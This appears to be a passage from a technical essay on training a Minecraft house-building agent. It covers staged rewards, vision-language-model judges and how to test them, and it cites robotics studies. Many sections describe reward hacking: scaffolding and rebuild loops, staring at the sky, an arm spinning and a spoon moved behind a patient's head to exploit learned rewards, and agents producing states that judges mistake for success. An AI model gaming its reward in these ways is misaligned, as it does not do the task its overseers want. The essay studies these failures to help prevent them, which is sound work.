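where P is the total share of the earlier stages and τ is the fraction of the current stage that has passed. Suppose choosing a site and blocks takes 25% of an average build and the walls take 35%. An agent halfway through the walls then gets 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.425, whether it took two minutes to get there or six.

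The reward model, SARM, learns to predict these labels from video frames and the positions of the robot's joints. One network predicts the stage, and another estimates the progress within it. Training also includes stretches of video played backwards, which show progress being lost. The researchers tested SARM on 36 attempts by real robots, split evenly among successes, partial successes and failures. It sorted 35 correctly, while the best earlier model, ReWiND, sorted 27. When trained without the backwards video, SARM sorted only 30 correctly because it overestimated progress in failed attempts.

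Chen and colleagues then used the model to choose which parts of 200 hours of demonstrations the robot should imitate. The robot learned mostly from stretches in which the progress score went up. The table shows the number of successes in 12 trials.

| Training | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate everything | 1 | 0 |
| Imitate only recordings under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
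| Weight by ReWiND's progress scores | 6 | 3 |
| Weight by SARM's progress scores | 10 | 8 |

Twelve trials are too few to say much about small differences, but 8 against 0 is unlikely to be luck. The main result concerns imitation, though, so it is weaker evidence of how the reward model holds up when an agent optimises against it for a long time.

Two features of the method would cause trouble with houses. The researchers discarded any recording that lacked the full sequence of stages, but a good builder might fit the door before the roof or skip a stage. The labels also measure progress by how long each stage usually takes. If choosing a site takes half a minute, it counts for only 8% of the progress, even though a bad site can spoil every later stage.

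Naming stages also requires new annotation for every task. *SARM2* (2026) avoids this with 21 basic actions that many tasks share, which cover over 90% of the time in 200 hours of recordings. Shared actions would probably help less with building, since placing a block is the same action whether it goes in a wall, a roof or a doorway that should stay open. The reward model in *Grana* (2026) instead takes descriptions of the subtasks as input, identifies the one that is still unfinished and estimates progress on it. A trainer could write a new list of subtasks for each kind of building and reuse what the model had learned from shorter tasks.

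### Stages found in demonstrations

If several demonstrations share a structure, software can look for the stages itself. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) describes an early method that looks for moments when the pattern of movement changes, such as when a driver stops pulling forward and begins to reverse. It groups changes that happen in similar situations across the demonstrations and treats each group as a subgoal.

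Rewarding the agent at each subgoal is not enough, because the agent could still reach the subgoals out of order. Krishnan and colleagues give the example of a grid where the agent must visit one place and then another, with a narrow passage between them. Inside the passage, the right direction depends on whether the agent has already visited the first place. HIRL therefore adds a yes-or-no mark for each subgoal and changes it to yes only if the previous subgoal is already marked yes. The six parts of the house would need only six marks, which is far less information than a full history of the build.

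From five demonstrations of parallel parking, HIRL found two intermediate subgoals, one for positioning the car and one for turning it before reversing. After 1,250 practice episodes, the agent parked successfully 93% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline without stages. When the researchers hid the car's speed from the agent, its success rate after 2,000 episodes was 86%, compared with under 10% for the baseline. But in a maze with only one route, which the ordinary method could already learn from the demonstrations, adding stages made learning 60% slower.

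Changes in movement are probably a poor guide to the stages of a Minecraft build. The player makes much the same movements when laying a wall and a roof, and changes movement whenever it turns round to look at the village. Splitting the build at every such change would produce dozens of parts that mean nothing to a rater.

### Stages read off a learned reward

*GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes in the objects instead. For each task, it starts with 25 videos of a simulated robot completing it from start to finish. A network represents each frame as a graph of the objects and the distances between them, leaving out the robot. It learns to place matching moments from different videos close together. The reward rises as the state gets closer to the average final scene, with a bonus when a classifier detects that the task is done.

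During a successful video, this reward tends to rise in steps. It jumps when the box opens or a shoe lands inside it, and changes less in between. GORDON cuts the videos at these jumps, then trains a separate reward and policy for each piece. On the three tasks the researchers plotted, the cuts closely matched the true ends of the stages, which the system was not given.

The next table gives success rates on the four long tasks.

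| Task | GORDON | Hand-written reward for each stage | RoboHorizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a drawer | 95.0% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| Put shoes in a box | 81.5% | 68.7% | 31.2% |
| Take shoes out of a box | 56.2% | 41.2% | 36.5% |
| Empty a container | 64.8% | 23.8% | 40.5% |
| Average | 74.4% | 49.0% | 39.1% |

RoboHorizon, which uses a language model to split the task and write the rewards, scores 35.3 points lower. But Protopapa and colleagues took its results from the original publication, which used a different simulator, rather than rerunning it. The hand-written rewards are a fairer comparison because they were tested in the same simulator with the same training budget.

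The best evidence for splitting comes from agents that had a single hand-written reward for the whole task. They opened the drawer in every trial but never put the item in it, and their success rate was zero on all four tasks. Agents with the same kind of reward, written separately for each stage, reached the 49% success rate in the table.

These "long" tasks have only two or three stages, and GORDON got the exact positions of the objects from the simulator. A Minecraft trainer could similarly supply a block map. Averaging the final scenes is a bigger problem. Every successful shoe video ends with the shoes in the box, but good houses differ, and the average of an oak house and a stone house might be closest to a patchwork of the two, which nobody wants.

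### Stages written from a person's comments

The stages can also come from a person's requests. In *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, a person watches a robot's attempt and comments on it in everyday language.

A language model first interprets the comment, for example by expanding "Actually red" into "Put the red cube on the bottom instead of the purple cube." It then plans the stages, and another model writes code that rewards each stage. The researchers train agents on several versions of the code, and the person picks a favourite.

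Over 116 comments, the chosen agents succeeded 87% of the time by the code's own measure, and people were more satisfied than before in 86% of cases. Removing the stage-planning step made the satisfaction score 22.2% worse.

People chose the version with the highest success rate only 66% of the time. For example, one person wanted the robot to push a ball to a place beside a bin. They preferred a version that nudged the ball weakly and never got it there over more successful versions that picked the ball up. The code defined success as the ball reaching that place, but the person cared more about the pushing.

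A builder could probably handle a comment such as "make the roof steeper" with a reward written as code, because code can read the roof's shape from a block map. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that writing rewards as code shifts much of the difficulty to splitting the task, choosing what to measure and getting access to it. For example, Minecraft has no variable for whether a house suits its village.

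### Agents that help people judge

The methods so far divide the work, but *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed dividing the judging too. In recursive reward modelling, people train a first agent on a task they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. In one of the paper's examples, the harder task is writing a fantasy novel, and the helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose.

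For the house, one helper could list every village block the builder changed. Another could check that the walls enclose a room with an entrance, and a third could find the moments of video most worth watching. People could train each helper by checking its reports against a block map or a short clip. A rater would then read the reports and watch the tour instead of watching the whole build.

This approach relies on three assumptions. Judging has to be easier than doing, which seems right for houses, since people who build badly can still spot a hole in a roof. The reward models have to learn accurately enough what people want. Each helper's task also has to be simpler and narrower than the builder's. Listing changed blocks clearly meets this condition, but judging whether a house suits its village may be nearly as hard as designing one that does.

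The helpers also have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks the farm, the builder can trample it without losing any reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the judging and another look for anything the first left out.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors build up from one level to the next. If six helpers each report correctly on 95% of houses and their mistakes are independent, all six will be correct on only about 74% of houses. Training could lower that figure, because the builder gets more reward for houses whose faults the helpers miss. They mention using several agents for the same check, or training agents to look for mistakes, but their paper is a proposal and doesn't test such a hierarchy.

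### When good parts make a bad house

The main objection to splitting is that every part can pass and the house can still be bad. Suppose the agent builds straight, level walls of the right material beneath a rock overhang, leaving no room for a roof. A rater who judges only the walls would approve them. The agent then cannot build a good roof, and the roofing gets the low score, even though the mistake was in where it placed the walls.

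Scaffolding causes a different problem, because the agent needs it in one stage and has to remove it in a later one. A rater of the wall stage might give +1 for each scaffolding block, since the agent needs it to reach the top. A rater of the clearing-up stage might give +1 for removing it. The agent then earns 2 for every block it puts up and takes down, so it can earn more by putting up scaffolding it doesn't need. Splitting the job creates this problem because it puts two actions that undo each other in different stages, where no rater sees both.

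Giving each stage its own potential doesn't solve this. If a scaffolding block adds 1 to the potential during the wall stage and subtracts 1 during clearing up, the potential falls by 2 per block when the stage changes. If the reward leaves out that fall, the agent is again rewarded both for placing a block and for removing it. If the reward includes it, an agent with ten scaffolding blocks loses 20 by finishing the walls and regains only 10 by clearing up, so it may learn to leave the walls unfinished.

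If every stage scores each scaffolding block as −1, the agent loses 1 when it puts up a block and gets 1 back when it removes it, so the two cancel. The agent then gains overall if the scaffolding lets it build enough wall. But raters who judge the wall stage on its own have little reason to mark scaffolding down.

The robot experiments show milder forms of the problem. Chen and colleagues note that their robot has to judge whether the shirt is flat enough, because poor flattening spoils the fold. In GORDON's task of putting shoes in a box, the three policies succeeded 98.8%, 98.8% and 95.0% of the time when tested separately. If their failures were independent, all three would succeed in a row about 93% of the time, but they did so only 81.5% of the time. That gap is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that the handovers caused extra failures.

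### Judging the joins

Raters could judge each part partly by how well it prepares for the next. For example, after comparing two sets of walls, a rater could also say which would be easier to roof. This resembles judging by regret, but the rater only has to look ahead one stage.

GORDON instead trains each policy to start from slightly altered versions of the situations that the previous stage is likely to leave behind, and uses a motion planner to move the robot's arm into position between stages. A roofing policy trained this way could cope with walls that are a block too long, but it couldn't roof walls that leave no space for a roof.

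Another option is to make the reward depend on whether the earlier work is in place. *RoboLongR* (2026) trains its reward model on the order of the stages and gives it a memory of the attempt so far. This kind of reward should be low for a roof floating above an empty site, however neat the roof looks.

Checking only neighbouring parts would miss some conflicts. Six parts in a row form fifteen pairs, of which only five are neighbours. For example, the choice of site limits the roof, even though two stages come between them. A rater judging the site therefore has to consider the whole house, which removes some of the benefit of splitting the build.

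### Adding a verdict on the whole

Raters can also compare the finished houses. But if their judgment is only added as an extra reward at the end, discounting makes that reward count for little in the early stages.

The verdict may be more useful for correcting the reward model. RoboLongR looks for attempts that repeatedly score well but still fail, and uses them to correct its rewards. For a builder, if houses with high scores on every part keep losing to houses with lower scores, the questions about the parts must be missing something, and the trainer can look at those houses to find out what. This takes far fewer verdicts than learning the whole reward from them, although someone still has to work out which part or join was at fault.

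Each part has to be checked independently of whatever marks it as finished. *Stage by Stage* (2026) measures a robot's results by whether each goal condition holds, regardless of whether its planner has marked a stage complete. On one set of long tasks, the system ended with 90.0% of the conditions met, against 67.0% for the comparison system. The paper reports complete successes separately, which matters for houses too, since a house could meet nine out of ten conditions and still have no entrance.

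### Plans that can change

An agent sometimes has to go back to an earlier part of a build. If the walls turn out too low for the roof, the agent should raise them, and the record should show them as unfinished again. HIRL's marks don't change back, because they record whether the agent has ever reached a subgoal. Zhang and colleagues recommend a memory that tracks which subgoals are complete, pending, or invalidated by later events.

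*Reasoning on Call* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates progress within the current subtask while the robot works. It detects trouble from unusual patterns in that estimate, and a separate output requests a change of subtask. A similar monitor for a building agent could detect that work on the roof has stalled for a minute and send the agent back to the walls.

Going back may be common. The system in *Stage by Stage* switched 676 times over 80 episodes between a learned policy and written code for controlling the robot. Most switches happened within a stage, but 137 came with a recovery and only 59 with an advance to the next stage. These are counts of controller changes, so they give only a rough idea of how often a plan needs revising.

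A plan that can change also gives the agent new ways to collect reward. If it earns 5 for finishing the walls, it could knock out a block and replace it to finish them again, much like the furnace loop in MineRL. So when a mark is cleared, the agent has to lose the reward that came with it. The agent also shouldn't control the list of parts, or it could drop the difficult ones and collect the reward for completing the rest.

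Splitting the build makes each answer more useful, but the checks take up a lot of raters' time. Raters must answer twelve questions for each pair of houses, one for each of the six parts, one for each of the five handovers and one for the overall verdict. At the BASALT raters' pace of 42 seconds an answer, that takes more than eight minutes per pair.

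## Using pretrained vision-language models as judges

At more than eight minutes per pair of houses, a rater gets through fewer than 60 pairs in an eight-hour day. A vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on large collections of images or video paired with text, might do the same work for much less money. Its training data includes many pictures of houses, doors and roofs, whereas a reward model trained from scratch has to learn what a doorway is from raters' choices. The trainer can also describe the task to a VLM in a sentence and change that sentence later without collecting new labels.

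A trainer can compute a reward from how well an image matches a description of the task, or ask the vision-language model (VLM) for a grade. The VLM can also replace human raters in comparing pairs of clips, and the trainer then fits an ordinary reward model to its answers.

### A reward from a sentence

The oldest of these methods uses CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its training pulled the embeddings of matching images and captions together. The reward for a frame x, given a sentence ℓ, is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

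$$r = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(\ell)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(\ell)\|}$$

where f is the image half of the network and g is the text half. If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) for the frame and (4, 3) for the sentence, the reward would be 24/25, or 0.96.

Fan, Wang and colleagues applied this idea to Minecraft in *MineDojo* (2022). Their model, MineCLIP, was trained on YouTube gameplay videos and the words spoken in them. It scores how well a 16-frame snippet matches a sentence, and agents trained on those scores learned short tasks such as shearing a sheep. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues used plain CLIP as the reward model, a method known as VLM-RM. A simulated humanoid learned poses such as kneeling and the splits from one-sentence descriptions, with no human comparisons.

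A single frame is enough to judge a pose, but it usually doesn't show who built a house. The villagers' own houses already match the description "a house in the style of the village", so an agent could collect reward by walking up to one and looking at it.

The simplest way to score a whole video is to average the embeddings of all its frames and compare the average with the sentence's embedding. The average doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so a recording of someone building a house gets the same score when played backwards.

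*RARM* (2026) reports that rewards that compare a video with a reference recording, including RoboCLIP, struggled on long robot tasks, probably because attempts differ in speed, include pauses or need corrections. Builders also vary their speed, pause and correct mistakes.

### Objects are easier than order

*ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) tests whether VLMs can follow a sequence of actions. The dataset has over 4,000 videos with step-by-step descriptions. More than 3,000 come from a simulated home, more than 900 from the real world and 53 from Minecraft. A level 1 video shows a single action, such as picking up an apple, and a level 8 video shows eight actions in a row. The Minecraft videos stop at level 3.

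For each video, a model scores several descriptions, and the highest-scoring one counts as its answer. In some sets, the descriptions differ in the objects they mention. In others, they differ in an object's state (an open or closed drawer) or in the action, such as heating a banana or putting it in the microwave without turning it on. The sets that test order use the same actions in different orders. For example, in one video someone puts a fork in a sink, turns on the water and picks the fork up again, while in another they pick up the fork, put it back and then turn on the water.

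The researchers tested CLIP, a smaller video model called ViCLIP, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. All three recognised objects well, but CLIP and ViCLIP did poorly on actions, and even GPT-4o had trouble with complex ones such as heating. On the order tests, CLIP and ViCLIP were barely better than always choosing the most common answer. GPT-4o's score began to fall after four actions and had roughly halved by eight.

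On ordinary sequences, however, CLIP did about as well with eight actions as with two, even though the researchers averaged its frames, which removed all information about order. It could match most videos to their descriptions from the objects alone. A judge that can distinguish a video of housebuilding from one of bridge building may therefore be unable to detect the order of the work.

GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, but some recent models have the same weakness. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested nine reward models that grade computer-generated videos. The two models that lead older benchmarks scored 53.1% and 48.5% on a test with shuffled frames, about the same as guessing. None of the five established benchmarks it examined predicted which models would be sensitive to frame order.

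*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) trained a video model with 8 billion parameters by rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.9% with frames in order, and from 40.0% to 42.9% with the same frames shuffled. The largest gain, from 17.1% to 27.6%, came with no frames. The model was fairly small and the test had only 105 questions, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models. They do show how a judge's score can improve without the judge making better use of frame order.

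### High scores for bad work

A model that judges building work also has to detect damage and poor workmanship. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three robot reward models with human evaluators on real robot videos. ReWiND was trained on successful recordings and altered copies of them. GVL uses a general VLM (here GPT-5) to analyse the frames and score each one. Dopamine is a VLM further trained on automatically generated progress labels.

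The videos came from RoboArena, a project in which people run several robot policies on the same task and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues added up each model's rewards over an attempt, then counted how often the totals ranked two attempts in the same order as the human scores.

| Type of task | Pairs ordered as people ordered them |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 72–77% |
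| Turning objects, pouring | low to mid 60s |
| Using tools | 52–62% |
| Guessing | 50% |

In one video from the researchers' own lab, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving high rewards. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup onto a plate and spilled some outside it, and GVL and ReWiND kept raising their scores as the nuts fell. The models also gave too much credit to shortcuts that only looked like completing the task. A builder judged this way could trample a farm while finishing a wall without losing any reward.

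Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers added up the rewards. ReWiND's training target for each frame of a successful recording is the fraction of the recording that has passed, so its output is a level of progress. Summing levels counts the same progress again at every later frame. Over ten frames, an attempt that stays at 0.8 and never finishes totals 8, while one that climbs steadily from 0.1 to 1.0 totals only 5.5. But the summing can't explain why scores rose during a spill.

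Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failures in the training data, since robotics datasets mostly keep successful attempts. To test this, they gave GVL examples of failure with its instructions. Written descriptions of typical failures hardly helped. Adding videos improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing. For pouring and tool use, GVL also needed a reward for each frame of the failed attempt, which improved agreement by about 10%. A trainer who wants a judge to mark down a blocked doorway should probably show it a recording of one, with scores that drop when the block is placed.

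### Training a robot on the grades

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) creates failed examples from videos of successes, because real failures are hard to collect. One method keeps the video but changes the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt to put it on a shelf. Another cuts the video short before the task is finished. A trainer could use both methods on recordings of people building houses, by asking for a desert house where the player built a snowy one or by ending the video before the roof goes on. Neither method would add footage of a player doing damage, such as trampling a farm.

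The researchers trained two VLMs on 45,072 examples to grade a finished attempt from 1 to 5. On 2,831 attempts whose grades people had checked, the larger model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.665 grades on average, the smallest error of 22 models. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google designed for robots, was off by 0.906. Leaving out the manufactured failures raised the smaller model's error from 0.845 to 1.450.

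The researchers then trained a real robot arm on these grades, starting from a policy that rarely succeeded. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

A robot can therefore learn a new task from a pretrained judge, and it learns more from a better one. Gemini sometimes made blatant mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed. When the researchers asked it to describe the video, it reported that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled.

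These attempts lasted at most 70 steps, and the judge gave one grade at the end of each. A single grade for building a house would cover about 7,800 steps, which would bring back the credit assignment problem. Lee and colleagues leave longer tasks with several stages to future work.

### Judges outside their home data

RoboReward 8B did less well on a benchmark from another group. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. RoboReward 8B scored 0.62, below the 0.68 of the general model it was built from. All five specialist models scored lower than the models they were built from, two of them only slightly.

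The two results are compatible because much of RoboReward's own benchmark consists of relabelled and shortened videos like those in its training data, while three quarters of the failures in FailBench happened naturally. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer judge. The judge reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new attempts by the type of robot it had trained on. For robots and labs that were not in its training data, it scored a random success above a random failure 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the base model without this training. A judge with excellent results on robot arms may therefore not work as well in Minecraft.

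Even 0.77 is low when most attempts fail. Suppose a judge is right about 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and the agent succeeds 5% of the time, like the robot with the monkey at the start. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge passes about 38 successes and 218 failures, so only 15% of the rewarded attempts are successes. If the mistakes were random, the agent could still learn, because a success would earn a reward far more often than a failure.

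But the mistakes in *FailBench* follow patterns. The researchers read the written reasoning of Gemma 4 31B, an open model that came second, and found that it tended to settle doubts in favour of success. In one video, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. In another, the gripper seemed to be holding some grapes from one camera angle, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. The model had all three views and still answered that the robot had succeeded. An agent can learn to produce the situations that a judge mistakes for success.

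Longer reasoning did not solve the problem, since the model's wrong answers involved more reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the video to the area that decided the outcome raised Gemini's score by 2.3 points. For houses, a trainer could likewise give the judge close-ups of the doorway and the places where the walls meet the roof.

### The best judges of late 2026

*RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, November 2026) is the newest broad test and covers 11 VLMs and 2,301 robot videos. The models had to judge whether the robot finished, find any harm it caused, and count its retries. The table gives balanced accuracy for the three strongest models.

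| Question | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen 3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the robot complete the task? | 89.7% | 86.8% | 84.2% |
| Which subtasks did it complete? | 85.8% | 85.0% | 81.6% |
| How serious was the worst harm? | 57.1% | 54.7% | 51.9% |
| How many times did it retry? | 58.4% | 50.8% | 52.8% |
| Could it still recover from a failure? | 65.3% | 64.5% | 59.9% |

Harm and retries each have three possible levels, so guessing would score 33% on each. Claude was right on over 93% of the videos without harm or without retries, but on only 34.1% of those with severe harm or with three or more retries. These are the worst cases to misjudge in a building task, because harm corresponds to damaging the village, and an agent that keeps placing and removing a block looks much like one that keeps retrying.

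An answer about harm or retries also counted as wrong if the model placed the event more than about three seconds from the right moment, and Claude placed fewer than half of the events correctly. This scoring was strict, but timing matters for training because a reward model has to penalise the right steps. The reference answers aren't perfect either. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol drafted them, and people reviewed about half. People also overlooked some brief retries and harmful events when they compared whole videos, so using human raters wouldn't guarantee accuracy.

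The best current judges are thus good at recognising a finished job but mediocre at judging how the agent did it. The evidence for this comes from robot manipulation, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test on builds lasting several minutes.

Many of these tests gave the models between 10 and 32 frames, which leaves long gaps between frames when the video is long. If a judge had 16 frames, as GPT-4o did in ViSTa, it would see one frame every 24 seconds in a video of an average BASALT house build, and a person places about 11 blocks in that time. An agent could break a villager's window and patch it with the wrong material between two frames, and the judge would see neither event.

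More frames help only if the judge can connect them. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) notes that robot reward models often work from pictures taken before and after an action and miss the context. It adds the history of the attempt to the input. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) deals with stages that look alike. If a picture could show a job 30% or 90% done, averaging gives 60%, which is wrong either way. The paper's model keeps a memory of earlier frames and picks the plausible estimate closest to its previous one. On a task with many mistakes, this cut the average error from 6.0 to 3.3 percentage points. However, the model needs training for each task, and the recordings average only 18 seconds.

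*Grana* has the most encouraging result for longer tasks. Training its reward model first on 200 mostly short tasks improved the model's estimates of progress after the researchers adapted it to tasks lasting several minutes. A bad list of subtasks would still make its estimates misleading. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that the score still rises smoothly in that case, but for the wrong procedure.

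### What to check before training

A trainer who controls the game can test a judge easily by using scripts to produce builds with known faults. Code can supply the right answer for some faults. *MineCEraft* (2026) contains 723 Minecraft construction tasks with programs that check the result, so a trainer could compare a judge's grades with those checks. Testing a judge on whether a house suits its village still requires human answers.

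The trainer can test whether a judge notices the order of events by showing it the same actions in two orders. The village house task requires a tour after the build. One script can build the house and then walk round it, while another walks the same route round the empty site and then builds. Both videos contain a house and a tour, but only the first meets the requirement. The trainer should also run the judge on the first video with its frames shuffled, and again with no frames. If the grade barely changes, the judge is responding to the objects in the video or to the wording of the question.

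One test uses a script to build a complete house and a bare front wall that looks identical from the path. The judge should grade the wall much lower when it sees all four sides. If it sees only the front, it should answer that there isn't enough evidence, so it needs a way to give that answer. ProgressLM, a judge for robot tasks, can already mark a question as unanswerable. A judge that passes both front views would teach the agent to skip the back wall, just as raters who see only the front do.

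**The agent finishes a good house and then dismantles it**, so the video includes the house but the site is empty at the end. A judge that mostly matches objects to words may still give the video a high grade. If the trainer plans to use the judge's score as a potential, the score should also return to its starting value. The script should carry out a real demolition rather than reverse a building video, because reversed video can show things that never happen in the game.

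Two further checks follow from the weaknesses above. In one, the agent builds nothing and gives a tour of a villager's house. In the other, two agents build identical houses, but one breaks a fence along the way and the final tour doesn't show the damage.

Each check needs many examples, in different villages and with different materials. One or two correct answers prove little, but a judge that guesses has only about a 2% chance of picking the better build in at least 15 of 20 pairs. The trainer should also keep separate counts of bad builds that pass and good builds that fail. A judge that rejects some good houses slows the agent's learning, while one that reliably passes a particular kind of bad house rewards the agent for building it.

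## Training the agent and catching exploitation

A judge that passes these checks, or a reward model fitted to human comparisons, can still train a bad builder. The checks cover only behaviour that somebody thought to script or record, but reinforcement learning searches for whatever behaviour scores highest. The trainer therefore has to keep checking both the agent and the reward model during training.

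### Why accuracy on old comparisons isn't enough

Trainers usually test a reward model by holding back some of the raters' comparisons and counting how many it predicts correctly. This measures how well the model scores the kinds of behaviour in those comparisons, but the agent soon starts behaving in ways they don't cover.

Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows the agent staring at the sky. The reward model is right about everything else, but it scores staring above any kind of building. Only about 0.2% of pairs contain such a clip, so the model can correctly predict 99.8% of the held-out comparisons. An agent trained on it gets the most reward by staring at the sky for the whole episode. If staring were ten times rarer in the data, the test accuracy would be higher, but the agent would be just as bad.

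Long episodes also magnify small errors. If the model overrates staring by 0.001 per step, the error over a 34-step clip is 0.034, which shifts a predicted preference by less than one percentage point, too little to notice in the raters' answers. Over a full episode of 14,400 steps, the error adds up to 14.4 before discounting, almost three times the reward of 5 for a finished house in the earlier examples.

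*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a limit that contains both problems. It concerns how far a learned reward can misjudge a new policy relative to the policy that produced the data:

$$\text{misjudgement} \le \sqrt{\frac{H\,C}{2\alpha}\times \text{excess loss}}$$

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, and the excess loss is how much worse the learned reward predicts comparisons than the true reward would. C is large when the new policy often takes steps that are rare in the data, and α is a constant. With everything else fixed, going from 100 steps to 7,800 raises the limit almost ninefold. The actual error may be much smaller than the limit, but a low loss alone doesn't make the limit low.

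Such proofs suggest labelling the agent's current behaviour as a remedy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), which is about language models, finds that comparisons closer to the policy's current behaviour can reduce the mismatch. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), the gap between an agent and a human depends partly on how much the states the agent visits differ from those in the preference data.

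### A spoon behind the head

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how misleading a reward model's accuracy can be in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They took expert agents for three simulated robot tasks and replaced between none and all of their actions with random ones to produce recordings of widely varying quality. Pairing each of 324 recordings with every other one gave 52,326 comparisons per task. A program used the true reward to label every comparison correctly. The researchers then trained agents for a million steps on the rewards learned from these comparisons.

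| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reinforcement learning itself worked. On all three tasks, the failing agents earned a higher total under the learned reward than the agents trained on the true reward did. For the reaching arm, the failing agents earned 45.0 and the others earned 3.4.

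That arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, faster joint movement came with slightly higher reward, so the model had learned to reward speed a little. Spinning moved the joints much faster than in the recordings, which made the reward for speed large. In the feeding task, the spoon had nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a lower signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the agent moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

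Tien and colleagues call it causal confusion when a reward model relies on something that accompanies good behaviour in the data but doesn't make it good. For example, people building a house in Minecraft probably look up a lot while laying the roof, so a reward model could learn that looking up is good.

More data of the same kind helped unevenly. Going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but success at scratching never passed 2%. In one test, a larger network matched the true reward better than a smaller one on the recordings, but worse on the behaviour that training produced. Tien and colleagues also trained a reward model for a running robot, and with enough comparisons it ranked the better agent first. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, so it is much simpler than a reward for building a house.

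The reward model's inputs mattered more. Removing irrelevant ones, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching arm's performance. But when a relevant input was hidden and the reward model couldn't observe the food, the agent fed the patient only 4% of the time. An agent with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time with the true reward, so the failure came from the reward model's missing input. The scratching agent improved greatly once the researchers gave the reward model a yes-or-no input for whether a scratch had happened.

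This is one more reason to give a building agent's reward model a block map and a record of finished subtasks, and a reason to leave out the camera angle unless raters care about it. It's also worth choosing comparisons that separate causes from coincidences, such as an agent looking up at a finished roof and one looking up at nothing. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, reduce this kind of confusion by using the model's uncertainty to help choose which comparisons to ask raters about.

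### Freezing the reward model in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens when the comparisons stop. They trained agents on nine Atari games, using clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. In most runs, a program compared the game scores in the two clips and answered in place of a rater. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, with 500 at the start and 6,300 spread over 50 million steps of training. The researchers refitted the reward model every 100,000 steps.

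They then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier by giving sensible scores from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

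Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting exploitation when they kept collecting new comparisons. The score sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when some comparisons were labelled wrongly. But once an agent exploits the reward model often, clips of the behaviour appear in the comparisons, raters mark it down, and the next version of the model scores it lower.

I would not treat this as a general fix. Tien and colleagues also tried fresh comparisons, adding ten attempts by the latest agent in each of 50 rounds. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the agent still did badly. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it suggests that success in Atari may not carry over to other tasks.

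A new agent trained on a frozen reward model faces another difficulty, because it starts with beginner's mistakes that may be rare in the model's training data. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this with a simulated running robot in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They let the first agent train for longer between rounds of comparisons, keeping the number of comparisons the same. This improved the first agent, but new agents trained on the resulting reward model did worse. The researchers suspect that nearly all the clips then showed good running, so the model learned little about how to get from bad running to good.

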